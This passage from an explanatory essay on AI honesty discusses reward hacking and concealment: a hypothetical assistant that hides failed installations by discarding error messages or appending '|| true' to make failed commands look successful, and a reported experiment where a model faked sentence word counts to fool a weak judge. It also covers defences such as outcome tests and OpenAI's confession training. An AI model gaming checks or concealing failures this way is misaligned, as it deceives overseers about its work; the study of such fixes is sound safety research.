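If s is 0.35 and q is 0.9, k has to be above about 0.85 for honesty to earn more than concealment. But then an assistant that gives up immediately and truthfully reports that it has not installed anything is certain to earn 0.85, while one that tries its best averages about 0.90. Because training adds so little reward for trying, the developers may end up with an honest assistant that does very little.

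With a better check, this repair can use a much smaller k. If disguised failures pass only half the time, k can be as low as 0.25. An honest attempt then averages 0.51, about twice the reward for giving up.

### Showing the evaluator more

The log could also show raters each command's exit code, a number that is zero if the command succeeded and nonzero if it failed. Discarding the error messages doesn't change this number, so raters would see that the installation failed. This change wouldn't disadvantage an assistant that doesn't try to conceal anything.

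But the assistant writes its own commands, and further training could favour adding `|| true` to the end of each one, which makes a failed command return zero. Evidence that the assistant can't alter is safer. After the assistant has finished, a separate program could run a small calculation that needs CUDA and check the answer. This tests whether CUDA works, so disguising the log wouldn't help the assistant pass.

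This is probably the most direct repair where it is available, because it removes the advantage that made the error spread. But someone has to build the outcome test, and many tasks don't have one. For example, no short program can check whether a research summary left out an awkward result. For such tasks, showing more usually means giving a person or a model judge longer records to read, which takes time and leaves more places where an error can go unnoticed.

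### Rewarding admissions separately

OpenAI has tried giving the model a separate reward for owning up. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual reward judges the answer.
2. A further instruction asks for a report. The model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and names anything it was unsure about.
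3. A separate reward model scores only the report, for completeness and accuracy.
4. The score for the report never changes the reward for the answer.

A model that cheated in its answer therefore keeps any reward it got for cheating and can get more by admitting it. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. OpenAI calculates this figure as a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions. The share of violations that went unconfessed would be about 8.8 percent if half of the answers broke the instructions, and about 22 percent if only a fifth did.

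The judge that scores the confession can also make mistakes, so the model could in principle learn to deceive it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why it expects training to favour honest confessions anyway. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of tricking the check. Tricking the check earns more reward on average. Even if the model could also trick the confession judge half the time, admitting the trick would earn more than hiding it as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time. That is likely, because the model only has to point to the code that cheats. In the growth formula, s can be high for confessing even when the original task is nearly impossible.

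One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and it learned to put the required number in brackets after a sentence that didn't have that many words. The judge got worse at detecting such failures as training went on. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures. The experiment supports the argument well, though a wrong word count is unusually easy to confess. A claim that a long proof contains a subtle gap would be harder to verify.

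Confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not by themselves prevent it. They also require an extra output and an extra judgement for every answer that developers want to examine. OpenAI calls the work a limited-scale proof of concept. Barak and colleagues note that a model may honestly answer the questions it gets and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about. Their monitor often did worse when it read the confession instead of the model's written reasoning, though some of the tests measured what had influenced an answer and were not designed to detect wrongdoing.

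In most of the missed confessions, the model was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate lies, but it means confessions can miss trained concealment, which requires no awareness. The assistant could discard error messages out of habit, without representing the habit as hiding a failure, and would then lack the information it needed to confess.

If developers use the confessions to find and penalise bad answers in the next round of training, admitting a failure reduces the model's reward, which removes the separation that made honesty rewarding. They can avoid this by using the confessions to find and repair faults in the task or the original check instead, though this takes longer.
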